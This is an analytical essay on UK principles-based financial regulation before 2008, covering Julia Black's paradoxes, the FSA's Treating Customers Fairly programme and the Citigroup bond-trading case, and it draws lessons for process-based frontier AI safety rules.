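# Principles-based financial regulation before 2008 and its lessons for process-based AI rules

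## What principles-based regulation was and how it resembles process-based AI rules

Under principles-based regulation, the regulator sets broad standards and expects each company to work out what it must do to comply. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the best-known regulator to use this approach was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's single financial regulator until 2013, and politicians in the United States held it up as a model. After the crisis, the phrase "principles-based regulation" became an embarrassment. Writers on artificial intelligence have since looked to banking for lessons, because some of the first laws on advanced AI also leave companies to work out much of what they must do to be safe.

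A bank funds its loans mostly with money that depositors can withdraw at short notice. If depositors doubt the bank, they can withdraw faster than it can call in its loans, and one failure can spread to other banks and interrupt payments and lending well beyond them. This is the usual reason for regulating banks more closely than businesses such as shops. The main protection is capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and takes losses first. A bank with £100 of loans, £92 of deposits and £8 of capital can lose £8 before its depositors lose anything. Owners often prefer less capital, because the same profit then gives them a higher return. Regulators therefore set a capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's funding that must be capital. By 2008 the largest banks calculated much of their own requirement with internal models, which were statistical models that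 the banks built and the supervisor approved.

### Three ways to write a rule

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) gives three versions of a requirement that brokers carry out their customers' orders promptly.

A bright-line rule has a single precise test. For example, a rule might require a broker to execute all orders for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Anyone can apply this rule, but a broker can easily evade it by combining small orders until they exceed 10,000. The rule can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, since some customers would get a better price if the broker spread their order over several days.

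A detailed rule keeps the one-day limit but also specifies who counts as a customer, what counts as an order, and when a broker may take longer over a large order. If the regulator has picked the right conditions, the rule fits its purpose better. However, it takes longer to apply, and its conditions can't cover every case.

A principle drops the deadline and requires the firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". It is as binding as the other two versions, but its wording is broad and evaluative and states the purpose of the requirement. That makes it hard for a firm to obey the principle on paper while defeating its purpose, which Black and other scholars call creative compliance. The firm can tell in advance what fairness requires only if it, the regulator and any tribunal understand the words in the same way.

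Black and colleagues scored the three types as follows:

| Type of rule | Ease of application | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Scope for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Low | High | High | High |

The "high" rating for the certainty of detailed rules needs qualifying. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) argues that precision increases certainty only up to a point. After that, more detail creates more gaps and more inconsistencies between provisions, and firms become less sure what the rules require. Black preferred a mixture, with principles on top and detailed rules beneath them where firms need definite requirements. The FSA had something like this in practice. Its Handbook ran to several thousand pages even when the FSA was most enthusiastic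 about principles.

### Black's four forms

Black's classification starts from the premise that a rulebook is a poor guide to how a regulator behaves. Formal principles-based regulation means only that broad principles have a leading place in the written rules. Substantive principles-based regulation is a set of working practices, which a regulator can adopt whatever its rulebook looks like. A regime with both is "full". A regime is "polycentric" when other parties, such as trade associations and consultants, help to settle what the principles mean. The FSA's approach to money laundering was polycentric because the FSA cut its own rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry steering group.

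Formal and substantive principles-based regulation do not always occur together. The securities commission of British Columbia could not get its principles-based statute brought into force, so it changed how it monitored and enforced the existing law. For the reverse case, in accounting, Black cites a comparison by the legal scholar David Kershaw, which found that the provisions governing Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, were almost identical to their British equivalents. British regulators nonetheless escaped much of the political fallout by describing their system as the principles-based one. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, later rearranged the scheme along two axes, formal or substantive and two-party or polycentric, but kept the distinction between text and practice.

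Substantive principles-based regulation can involve any or all of five practices. In one, the regulator and the firm settle what a principle means through repeated discussion, arguing more from its purpose than from its literal wording.

A firm that must interpret a principle risks having the regulator or a court later reject its reading. If every wrong reading brought a fine, firms would demand detailed rules, which would soon replace the principles. So the regulator negotiates first and imposes heavier sanctions only when a firm fails to respond. It can still punish a firm for breaching principles alone, as the FSA did with Citigroup in 2005. The bank's London traders had used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and had then bought some back at lower prices. No specific rule forbade the strategy, because nobody had imagined it, so the FSA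 relied on two principles, one on skill and care and one on management and control. It fined the bank £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in profit.

The remaining practices are a focus on outcomes, a shift of responsibility to firms and a reliance on their internal controls. The regulator describes outcomes in qualitative terms, such as acting with integrity, because firms can easily game numerical targets. Firms decide more for themselves what to do, and they continually argue with the regulator about how much guidance it owes them. Scholars call the reliance on internal controls meta-regulation, meaning that the regulator supervises a firm's own control systems instead of supervising its conduct directly. Before the worst of the crisis, Black pointed out a weakness in this approach, which is that a firm builds its systems mainly to serve its own ends, above all profit. Firms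 need regulation because those ends don't always match the public's.

### How the approach rose in Britain

Britain's first set of principles for investment firms came out of a quarrel between regulators. The Financial Services Act 1986 had created a central body, the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), and several self-regulating organisations (SROs), which wrote and enforced rules for their own members. An SRO's rules had to protect investors to the same standard as SIB's. But once SIB had recognised an SRO, it could not order the SRO to change its rules. SIB's only sanction was to withdraw recognition, which was too drastic for everyday use.

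Parliament changed the balance with the *Companies Act 1989*, which created a power to issue statements of principle for every authorised investment firm and made breach of one a ground for discipline. Black (1993) recounts in *Regulators as Rule Makers* that SIB also gained the power to apply some of its own rules directly to members of the SROs. It used these powers to issue ten principles and forty core rules. Black's 2008 article dates the ten principles to 1992, but her article with Hopper and Band puts the start of the system in 1990. Black says the main purpose was to settle SIB's position against the SROs, and that the benefits people later claimed for principles were secondary. She is well placed to judge, having talked to officials on both sides for her 1993 doctoral thesis.

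The FSA, which took over from SIB and the SROs, drew on those ten principles for its own eleven. The FSA's *Principles for Businesses Instrument 2001* sets them out in a two-page table. Principle 6 is the duty of fair treatment from the order-execution example. Principle 3 requires reasonable care in organising the business, "with adequate risk management systems". Principle 4 covers capital in one sentence: "A firm must maintain adequate financial resources." Much more detailed capital rules supplemented it.

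At first the FSA treated the principles as a backstop. Its chairman told investment banks in 1999 that cases resting on a principle alone would be few. By June 2006 its chief executive, John Tiner, was saying the opposite, that the FSA intended to bring more of them. In April 2007 it published a paper, *Principles-Based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*, announcing a general shift. Black summarises the four reasons it gave:

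- Detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public.
- Standards that focus on outcomes would last longer in a fast-changing market.
- Senior managers and small firms could understand principles more easily than a mass of detail.
- A thick rulebook drew attention to the letter of the rules and away from their spirit.

These are respectable arguments, and academics had already made most of them. The FSA also offered firms an incentive. According to *FSA to reward good "principles-based" practice*, a trade press report, firms that engaged openly and had good controls could expect less frequent risk assessments and perhaps "relatively lower levels of regulatory capital". A bank that persuaded the FSA it was well managed might therefore have to hold less capital against the risk of its management failing. The FSA knew its staff would need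 to be good at judging firms' management and controls, and Langton (2007), in *FSA sets out future of regulation*, reported Tiner's plans to recruit and train people with those skills.

There was also a commercial motive. London and New York were competing for international financial business, and Black has no doubt that politicians and regulators used principles to compete, at least in what they said. A report by the consultancy McKinsey for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer recommended that the United States adopt its own principles, and Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary, took up the idea. But Roel Campos, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared London's lightly regulated junior stock market to a casino, then complained that journalists had taken the remark out of context. Because of this competition, a British regulator who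 wanted to be stricter with the big international banks risked being accused of driving business abroad. This doesn't prove that the FSA's stated reasons were insincere, and Black does not say they were.

### The comparison with AI rules

A process-based AI rule requires a developer to have and follow a risk-management process but lets the developer decide much of what that process contains. Such rules apply to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's law SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, requires each large developer to design, publish and carry out its own plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise has its signatories submit their own frameworks, though these must meet specified criteria. In these safety frameworks, a developer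 says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists differences between frameworks in risk thresholds, in how often developers run tests, and in whether the most drastic response is to pause development or to delete the model. Process-based AI rules resemble the FSA's regulation of banks because the FSA also relied on powerful firms to judge risks that they understood better than it did and had a commercial interest in taking.

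Several authors have drawn on banking or on the theory behind its regulation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the distinction between principles and rules to frontier AI and cite Black's work. They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build up regulators' expertise, and move towards specific rules over time. Their case rests on seven stated assumptions, including that risks are changing quickly, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that regulators are nonetheless better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If the assumptions fail, they say, heavier use of rules might be preferable. Of these four assumptions, the last can be tested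 most directly against the history of bank supervision.

Other papers draw different lessons from banking. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls frontier AI "structurally analogous" to banking before 2008, because finding a risk is different from acting on it and because reviewing models one at a time will miss risks that build up across the industry. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats bank supervision as a success worth copying, but cites the Swiss bank collapse of 2023 as a reminder that supervisors must use their powers. Both papers use the analogy to support a proposal for AI. Neither the failures before 2008 nor the longer record of supervision is enough alone to establish which features of banking apply to AI.

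### Outcomes and processes

The terms make this comparison confusing, because the FSA and its supporters presented principles-based regulation as the opposite of process rules. In a December 2006 speech quoted in *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007), Dan Waters, the FSA's director of retail policy, described it as a shift away from looking at firms' processes and towards outcomes. At an FSA conference in May 2007, a speaker defined the approach as relying on principles and high-level rules, "not prescription of processes" (*Principles matter, FSA says*). By these descriptions, a law that requires AI developers to have a risk process looks like the kind of regulation the FSA was trying to move away from.

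The FSA's supervision of large banks was different. Adair Turner, who became its chairman in 2008, told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that supervisors in Britain and elsewhere had seen their basic task as making sure that processes, procedures and systems were in place, and had left it to each bank's managers to make sensible decisions. Black, who reports this evidence, adds that the FSA looked at organisational structures and reporting lines and did not think it should question a bank's overall strategy. Turner was speaking after the crash about a policy he had inherited, and had good reason to stress the break with it. Still, this was an admission by the regulator's own chairman, and it fits the terms on which the FSA had offered lighter supervision to firms with good controls.

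When FSA spokesmen rejected process rules, they meant that the FSA did not want to write firms' procedures, which was true. But its supervision still focused on process, because supervisors examining a large bank looked mainly at the procedures the bank had written for itself, and much less at whether its lending and trading were safe.

The FSA regulated retail business differently, which may be why a director of retail policy could talk credibly about outcomes. Its Treating Customers Fairly initiative, built on Principle 6, set six outcomes for firms that sold to the public. The FSA followed products from design through to after-sales service, and firms had to produce evidence of results, including from staff who posed as customers. Black calls this very far from light touch. She attributes the contrast with wholesale banking partly to politics, because mis-selling had a long history, consumers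 vote, and no foreign financial centre was competing to sell pensions to British households.

Despite the different labels, process-based AI rules resemble the FSA's supervision of large banks in that the developer writes the procedure and the law requires it to have one and follow it. The FSA's rules on conflicts of interest are even more similar. They required firms to review their own business, identify where conflicts might arise and adopt policies to manage them. Black and colleagues singled them out as "a radically different form of regulation" because the FSA prescribed no procedures and specified the result only in the most general terms.

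They also noticed that a firm may cautiously set lower standards for itself if a regulator can hold it to them. California's law appears to create the same incentive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less, unless someone else can say that it promised too little.

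## How broad principles acquired specific meanings

In British finance, the FSA could tell a firm that it had promised too little, but only after deciding what its own principles required. Principle 6 obliged firms to treat customers fairly, but it didn't specify whether a bank could sell a risky investment to a customer who was happy with it but didn't understand it. Firms and the FSA came to disagree over much the same question.

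Black identified seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. In each, the approach can undermine a benefit it promises, or needs that benefit to exist already. The first three arise while people turn a vague text into settled practice.

### Interpretive communities

Black's account of how a rule gets its meaning draws on literary theory. Stanley Fish, an American literary scholar, argued that people can interpret a text only because they belong to an interpretive community, a group that has learned to read in the same way. In 1971 he left a list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard and told his next class, which was studying seventeenth-century religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students found religious symbols in it because they had learned to look for them. Morss recounts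 in *Who's Afraid Of The Big Bad Fish?* (2003) that Fish later criticised the law on similar grounds, accusing it of maintaining a false image of itself as above interpretation and moral judgement.

Black applied the idea to financial regulation in her book *Rules and Regulators* (1997). A rule works as its writer intended only if the people applying it read it as the writer does, so they need to belong to the same interpretive community. This means nobody can tell from a rule's wording alone whether it is certain. In a 2007 lecture, Black gave the example of "consideration", which English contract law requires and which means roughly that each side must give something in return for what it gets. The term is clear to a lawyer and obscure to almost everyone else. Fish was describing how all reading works, but Black treated interpretive communities as something a regulator could deliberately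 build.

Repeated contact helps to hold such a community together, as does agreement on what a rule is for and who has the last word. Montana's speed limit had little of this support. From 1995 to 1999 the state set no numerical limit and required drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. It repealed this rule after its supreme court found it so vague that it violated the state constitution (Ford 2010, *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*). Ford warns that driving and finance are not really analogous. One difference is that a driver might talk to a police officer for a few minutes every few years, while a bank could ask the FSA what it meant, argue about the answer and ask again.

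### An unwritten number on London's junior market

AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, had a strong interpretive community. Many of its rules were principles, and every company that joined had to retain a nominated adviser, or "Nomad", to guide it on what those principles meant. For example, a Nomad had to make sure that the company had "appropriate" corporate governance. The Exchange, the Nomads and the companies worked out what "appropriate" required through many dealings with one another.

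AIM's rules did not specify what proportion of its shares a company had to make available to the public when it joined. Black reports that in practice the Exchange expected at least 10%, and that people in the AIM community knew this. The paradox of interpretation is that the written rule stays general, which is supposed to give firms flexibility, but the regulator applies it as if it contained a number.

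Regulators have ordinary reasons for doing this. Rules of thumb save officials from thinking through every case from scratch and help them treat firms consistently. Sometimes a regulator has also deliberately chosen a policy but hasn't published it. In either case, the regulator may end up with detailed rules that outsiders cannot read. Black compares this with what the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen called "acoustic separation", in which officials apply one version of the law and the public hears another.

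AIM's unwritten understandings worked well among people who already shared them. When outsiders arrived, they needed those understandings in writing, so the Exchange had to make some of them explicit, and in 2007 it restated its rules. The community remained largely intact.

Different communities can also interpret the same principle differently. The European Union's main directive on investment firms required them to act in their customers' best interests. Black thought the FSA might use this requirement to justify imposing its whole Treating Customers Fairly programme, which many other member states would not demand. The directive was meant to harmonise national rules, but the same words could produce very different obligations in the UK and elsewhere in the EU.

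Detailed rules also depend on shared interpretation, as Black insists. Ford accepts that rules are more certain than principles in the abstract, but denies that they are more certain than principles backed by a working interpretive community and a capable regulator. She adds that officials stretch or narrow rules to fit the case, so rules and principles become more alike in practice. In *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, Cunningham (2007) goes further and disputes that anyone can sensibly label a whole legal or accounting system "rules-based" or "principles-based".

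The objection is correct, but a principle can still be much harder than a rule for an outsider to follow. Suppose the Exchange had written the 10% figure into AIM's rules. People would still have had to agree on which shareholders counted as "the public", such as whether a founder's cousin did. But a newcomer would have known that there was a threshold and roughly where it lay. A newcomer couldn't have learned from the general wording that any threshold existed. Principles therefore make firms more dependent on people who already know how the regulator interprets them, some of whom charge for that knowledge.

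### How the FSA gave "fairly" a meaning

Treating Customers Fairly is the best example of the FSA building up the meaning of a principle on purpose. Black traces how it grew. In 2002 the FSA was gently encouraging firms to think about how they treated their customers. By 2004 it was also examining how firms designed their products, which regulators had previously left mostly alone. In 2005 it told senior managers what steps to take to build fair treatment into their firm's culture. In July 2006 it published the programme's six outcomes:

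- Consumers can be confident that fair treatment is central to a firm's culture.
- Firms design products for identified groups of consumers and aim their marketing at those groups.
- Firms give consumers clear information before, during and after a sale.
- Any advice suits the consumer's circumstances.
- Products perform as firms have led consumers to expect, and the service is of an acceptable standard.
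- Firms put up no unreasonable barriers when consumers want to switch, claim or complain.

Without writing any new rules, the FSA required each firm to define what fairness meant in its own business, find where it fell short, plan improvements, carry them out and monitor the results. The FSA gave firms until the end of March 2007 to begin implementing their plans, but did not make clear what would happen to those that missed the deadline.

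The meaning of fairness developed through repeated discussions that Black calls regulatory conversations. A firm might propose a way to show that it complied, and its supervisors would judge the proposal against the principle's purpose. The FSA could see what many firms were doing, so it published examples of good and poor practice for other firms to compare themselves with. Discussions with a few firms could thus lead to expectations that applied to all firms.

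Firms wanted to use surveys of satisfied customers as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA replied that financial products are opaque and customers can't assess suitability for themselves, so a customer might be satisfied with a product that was quite wrong for them. The FSA had the stronger argument, because someone who buys a pension at 40 may not discover for 25 years that it was a poor choice, and a survey a month after the sale will mostly measure whether they liked the salesperson.

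The dispute also shows that these conversations had limits. Black explains that a firm and its supervisor can't give a principle any meaning they agree on, because the meaning has to serve the principle's purpose. She describes a "battle for interpretive control" among those who might decide what serves that purpose. Her earlier article *Regulatory conversations* (2002) explores the idea that language is connected to power and can entrench one group's view of the world. In this case, the FSA could back its reading with the threat of enforcement. Consultants and advisers often took part in such conversations, but consumers, whose fair treatment was the subject, rarely did.

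The FSA did not have complete control either, because firms could appeal against its disciplinary decisions to the Financial Services and Markets Tribunal. After one case in September 2007, Black thought the Tribunal might expect the FSA to have told firms fairly precisely what conduct it wanted, even where no detailed rule existed. The Tribunal could therefore reject the FSA's reading of a principle even if the whole industry had accepted it.

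Making policy this way also had a constitutional drawback. When the FSA issued formal rules, the law required it to consult the public and analyse costs and benefits. It could change its interpretation of Principle 6 in a discussion paper without doing either, although it did begin to consult more formally on Treating Customers Fairly as the programme expanded.

### Too much guidance

The FSA had promoted principles partly because managers could understand them. But when it began to explain Principle 6, firms had to look for its expectations in progress reports, case studies, factsheets, self-assessment questionnaires, letters to chief executives and many speeches. Compliance officers and their lawyers studied each speech for hints of a change in approach, afraid that they had missed something. Black calls this the paradox of communication, in which a regulator can state clearly what it wants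 in a plain-language principle, but explaining the principle further can leave people less sure.

Firms were partly responsible for this, because each request for guidance gave the FSA a reason to issue more. Salmon's *Rules vs Principles in London* (2007) quotes a *Financial Times* article in which Ian Morley, who ran a London brokerage, complained that the FSA's approach seemed "to lack courage" and might leave firms craving certainty.

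Guidance was not officially binding, so a firm could ignore it and still comply with the principle. According to Black, most firms treated most of it as binding anyway. They had some reason to, because in 2007 the FSA was consulting on a change that would let it take guidance into account in enforcement cases, including informal guidance in speeches and letters. The FSA also said that its settlements with firms had value as precedents. Black doubted this, because a settlement is a compromise reached by bargaining, which is a poor way to establish what a principle means.

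A firm's internal policies could even create obligations that the FSA could enforce. Black cites a case in which the FSA penalised Deutsche Bank for breaching rules that did not apply to it, on the grounds that the bank's own policy was to follow them.

Lawyers found all this especially hard to accept, and Black thinks their approach to interpretation is a more fundamental reason than the volume of paper. Lawyers learn settled methods for interpreting texts and expect courts to respect precedent. Regulators reason from a rule's purpose and the consequences of different readings, and they may bring a case partly to make an example of someone. Black admits that this contrast is something of a caricature, since many regulators are lawyers, but she often heard that managers liked principles while lawyers and compliance staff did not.

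Much of lawyers' work is advising on uncertain law, so uncertainty alone can't explain their dislike of the principles. Black suggests that this kind of uncertainty was unfamiliar and that careful drafting could do little to reduce it. She also suspects that much of the complaint was political and was really about how much power a regulator should have. If courts had applied the principles, lawyers might have objected less, though senior managers and regulators would have objected more.

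### Guidance as a shield

The FSA could write less guidance itself by letting the industry write it. It had already done so for money laundering. Black considers that change worthwhile but easy, because the deleted rules had mainly repeated legislation or the industry steering group's own guidance. The FSA went further on "soft commissions", the goods and services that brokers give fund managers in return for their business. Different parts of the industry disagreed over these, and the FSA required their representatives to agree on guidance.

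The FSA then created a general system for approving, or "confirming", guidance written by trade associations and others. It said that confirmed guidance would act as a "shield" and not a "sword". A firm that followed the guidance could cite it as a defence against enforcement, though the guidance did not have the full legal status of a safe harbour. A firm could also comply with the principle in some other way, and the FSA would not use its departure from the guidance against it.

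Firms were still formally free to meet the principle in their own way, but only the industry's method gave them protection from FSA action. A firm therefore had good reason to use that method unless its own was much cheaper or better. As a result, confirmed guidance could become the normal way to comply even if the FSA never punished anyone for ignoring it.

It therefore mattered who wrote the guidance. Under the FSA's November 2006 proposals, a trade association had to show that it had considered the effect on consumers, and the FSA could tell it to consult particular groups. The proposals contained no general duty to consult and no cost-benefit analysis. Black warned that narrow self-interest might dominate the process. She also saw a danger for the associations, which existed to argue the industry's case but would now be helping the regulator to set its standards.

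### Why flexible rules can make firms cautious and alike

In *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008), Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, argued that firms' fear of misreading a principle could cancel the flexibility that principles are meant to provide. He wrote that people who face unpredictable liability tend to adopt the most conservative interpretation available, especially if they have enough money to be worth suing. They then behave as if they were subject to a rule. Worse, nobody intended that rule, because it comes from guesses about what might cause trouble. He proposed protecting people who exercise their judgement in good faith.

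Schwarcz's examples came from areas where courts decide what the law means. Black thought the problem might be worse where a regulator decides, because firms find regulators' reasoning harder to predict, and she built his argument into her paradox of compliance. Research that Black cites, much of it from accounting, provides some evidence for the paradox's first step. It found that people worry more about getting a principle wrong than a precise rule, and are less likely to look for ways around the principle. This caution helps a regulator prevent evasion but may also discourage firms from experimenting when the regulator wants them to.

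Black added that firms may become alike as well as cautious. This can happen because the regulator accepts only certain practices or because firms treat its examples as rules. It can also happen through advisers. Treating Customers Fairly brought much business to large firms such as Deloitte and PwC, and to law firms, trainers and smaller specialists. A fairly small group of consultants sold many clients systems for demonstrating compliance, and carried practices anonymously from one client to another. Black heard talk of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive models.

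She draws on Michael Power, a scholar of accounting and risk management, to explain why the products were so similar. Consultants take a practice that suited one organisation, remove the particulars and describe what is left as a general process, which they can sell to almost anyone. They vary the details to distinguish themselves from competitors but keep the core familiar because clients want reassurance. An American framework for internal controls spread this way in the 1990s and became the standard method of risk management in companies and public bodies.

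Black's evidence about Treating Customers Fairly is thin. She acknowledges that nobody had yet studied in detail how firms were implementing it, and she relies on anecdotes and consultants' advertisements. The accounting research also found that managers took less expert advice when they faced principles, because they thought the right answer was more open to argument, which makes a boom in consultancy surprising. Firms may have hired consultants because the FSA wanted proof that they had a process for treating customers fairly, which consultants could supply without a definitive reading of "fairly".

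### Large banks before the crisis

In the years before 2008, large banks became more alike, but they did not become cautious. Ford (2009) argues in *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty* that regulators let banks rely on internal risk models without examining them closely enough. In Ford's account, this enabled a "behavioral cascade", and flawed methods increased the risk to the financial system.

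This apparent counterexample is compatible with Schwarcz's argument. He claimed only that people become conservative when they face unpredictable liability, and large banks had little reason to expect the FSA to reject their judgement. Black points out that the FSA's close supervision of retail firms did not extend to the financial soundness of big banks. Schwarcz's argument would therefore predict, roughly, that retail firms would spend heavily on compliance while large banks took on more risk. The fit is not perfect, because some retail firms were careless too. In May 2008 the FSA fined Land of Leather, a furniture chain, £210,000 for letting untrained staff sell payment protection insurance, and fined its chief executive £14,000.

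The word "conservative" is also ambiguous, because the reading of a principle least likely to bring liability may not be the safest for the bank. If every large bank uses the same method for estimating losses and supervisors accept it, a compliance department takes little legal risk by copying it, even if the method badly underestimates losses. A bank that used a harsher method would have to explain to shareholders why it was earning less than its rivals. Banks can therefore lend recklessly while being cautious about regulation, and that caution may even help reckless lending spread.

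Black's claim about uniformity fits the crisis better, although the banks' convergence doesn't show that consultants caused it. Banks also shared international standards, and in a rising market they had the same reasons to want low estimates of risk. Ford argues that requiring people to give reasons for their decisions stops working when the main participants' interests are aligned, as they tend to be during a bubble. In those conditions, the people hearing a bank's reasons rarely object because they already want to agree.

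The shared understanding of an interpretive community can be wrong. Black defines certainty as shared understanding, and by that standard large banks and their supervisors had a good deal of it before 2008. They broadly agreed on what sound risk management looked like, but they were mistaken. Ford concludes that regulators have to take part in the community as active sceptics. She thinks that a lack of diversity and independence may have contributed to groupthink, and suggests opening the discussion to people other than technical experts. The FSA refused to accept retail firms' surveys of happy customers as proof of suitable sales, but according to Black, it was far more willing to believe large firms' accounts of themselves.

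## Why enforcement, internal compliance and trust depended on one another

A regulator can reasonably believe a bank's account of itself if the bank is honest, understands its own risks and expects trouble when it gets them wrong. Black's last four paradoxes, on enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust, concern these conditions and are connected. Firms won't take principles seriously unless the regulator punishes breaches. Fear of punishment makes more work for their compliance departments, which check that the firm obeys the rules. Firms may then treat a breach as one more business risk to manage, which gives the regulator less reason to trust them and more reason to punish them.

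### How much punishment principles can survive

Black uses the term "interpretive risk" for the danger that the regulator or a court will reject a firm's reading of a principle. She says a regulator can reduce this risk by issuing guidance, which makes a wrong reading less likely, or by enforcing leniently, which makes the consequences of a wrong reading less severe. For example, it can accept reasonable care as a defence. The FSA's policy was lenient in some respects. The FSA had to show that a firm was at fault before punishing it for breaching a principle, and customers could not sue a firm for such a breach.

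A firm that expects little punishment for misreading a principle has little reason to work out what it requires. Black's enforcement paradox is that regulators who rarely punish breaches of principles confirm their critics' suspicion that principles are too easy on firms, while regulators who punish every mistake drive firms to demand detailed rules.

Principles also give officials less to point to in an argument. An inspector who tells a factory owner that the rule requires fire doors of a certain size will usually win. If the inspector says the factory lacks "a safe system of work", the owner can dispute what that means. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who concluded that negotiation over principles suits firms that know what they should do and want to do it, whereas bright-line rules work better on ignorant and unwilling firms. A regulator following this advice has to know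 which kind of firm it is dealing with.

Firms that lose an argument over a principle often complain that the regulator has changed the rules after the event. SIB, the FSA's predecessor, met this complaint when it ordered firms to review personal pensions that they had mis-sold. It relied on broad requirements that advisers know their customers and recommend suitable products, but regulators had not acted during the years of mis-selling. SIB had enough determination and political support to insist on the review. In 2020 the head of enforcement at the FCA, one of the FSA's successors, was still answering the same complaint. He said that the firms it had punished in the past year had shown no reasonable planning or foresight (Accountancy Age, *FCA say firms act without "foresight"*, 2020).

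### The Citigroup bond trades

The FSA's action against Citigroup shows what enforcing principles could achieve and what it left unclear. In July 2004 Citigroup was encouraging its European government bond traders in London to take more risk with the bank's own money. One of them saw an opportunity on MTS, an electronic platform that required dealers to keep posting prices at which they would buy and sell. At any moment MTS displayed firm offers to buy billions of euros of bonds. A bank that accepted them all at once could sell a huge quantity before other dealers lowered their prices. The traders nicknamed this plan "Dr Evil" and adapted their software to carry it out.

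The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2005) reconstructs what happened on 2 August:

- From 9:12, the traders bought bond futures, which are contracts to buy bonds later at a fixed price. Futures and bond prices move closely together, and both rose.
- Shortly before 10:29, the software sent 188 orders to sell bonds on MTS within 18 seconds. The traders wanted to sell €8–9 billion but aimed for €11–12 billion, because they guessed that 20–30% of the sales would fail. The guess was wrong.
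- Confirmations arrived slowly, so the traders thought the software hadn't worked and ran part of the programme again.
- They sold €11.3 billion on MTS, not far short of a normal day's trading on the whole platform. Sales elsewhere brought the total to €12.9 billion.
- They had now sold €3.8 billion more than they intended. About an hour later they bought that amount back.

The bank made $18.2 million, or £9.96 million. The volume dealers were offering to trade in the 119 targeted bonds fell from €12.4 billion at the last quotes before the sale to €195 million within ten minutes. Some dealers withdrew their quotes for up to three days. MTS responded on 4 August with a bright-line rule that limited trades to €1 billion in any two minutes, or to a fifth of a recent average if that was higher. It dropped the rule five weeks later.

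The FSA had no such rule to apply, so it relied on its principles about care and control. It found that the traders and their managers had never agreed how big the trade would be. A senior manager had approved a position of 25,000 to 40,000 futures contracts, and the traders bought the equivalent of about 55,000. Nobody had asked the bank's compliance, legal or independent risk staff to consider the plan. The FSA called the bank careless but not reckless. It took the bank's profit from the trade, added a £4 million penalty and punished no individuals.

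Citigroup broke no specific FSA rule, but it did break other bodies' rules. Eurex, the German futures exchange, fined it €5,000 for failing to register one trader. In October 2005 the MTS appeals board found that the bank had violated the platform's regulations (*MTS Wise Men Committee*, published by Mondo Visione, 2005). The regulation it violated required fairness, honesty, professionalism and diligence, so it was also a principle.

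The FSA's decision gave other banks little idea of what they could do. *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*, an article in the trade magazine GlobalCapital, asked whether the trade would have been acceptable if managers had overseen it properly. The FSA's spokesman would only repeat that Citigroup had been careless. The bank's European investment banking chief said that it had broken no rules and that the issue had always been control. Jayanth Varma argued in *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense* that the FSA had used irrelevant provisions to impose a penalty without proving a serious charge.

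Varma's criticism goes too far. The traders planned to sell around two-thirds of the platform's normal daily volume in a few seconds, and a careful bank would have considered what that might do to the market. But the FSA objected to how Citigroup had made the decision and didn't say that disrupting the market was wrong in itself, so another bank could have concluded that the same trade was permissible if its compliance department approved it.

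The penalty was also a weak deterrent, although GlobalCapital described the total of £13.96 million as the FSA's second-largest fine. A bank that gains £9.96 million if the regulator doesn't act, and loses £4 million if it does, will profit on average unless the chance of punishment exceeds about 71%. This calculation leaves out the considerable damage to the bank's reputation. European governments were furious at the treatment of their bonds, and senior Citigroup bankers, including the chief executive, apologised for the trade or distanced the bank from it.

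Regulators later had a more specific rule to use. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the same Citigroup company £33.9 million for breaching three broad requirements and a rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024). That rule still requires "effective" systems, so someone has to judge what is effective.

### Why tough enforcement needs political support

The FSA relied more on principles in its enforcement after the Citigroup case. According to Black's figures, taken from the FSA's annual reports, it based 30% of its enforcement actions on principles alone in 2006/07 and 44% in 2007/08. These percentages don't show how much enforcement there was in total. The FSA's fines were generally lower than American ones, and its new readiness to enforce principles did not extend to banks' financial soundness.

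Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, offers an explanation for why a regulator might hold back. She started from responsive regulation, the approach of negotiating first and escalating later. For *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), she studied how Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, pursued cartels between 1997 and 2003. She drew on 83 interviews with officials, lawyers and businesspeople, and focused on four cases that the people involved considered among the regulator's most successful.

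The ACCC first had to escape what scholars call the deterrence trap. A fine may be too small to outweigh the profits from breaking the law, but a fine large enough to do so may bankrupt the firm and hurt its employees and creditors. In one of Parker's cases, a cartel of fire protection companies made estimated profits of more than fifty times the penalties.

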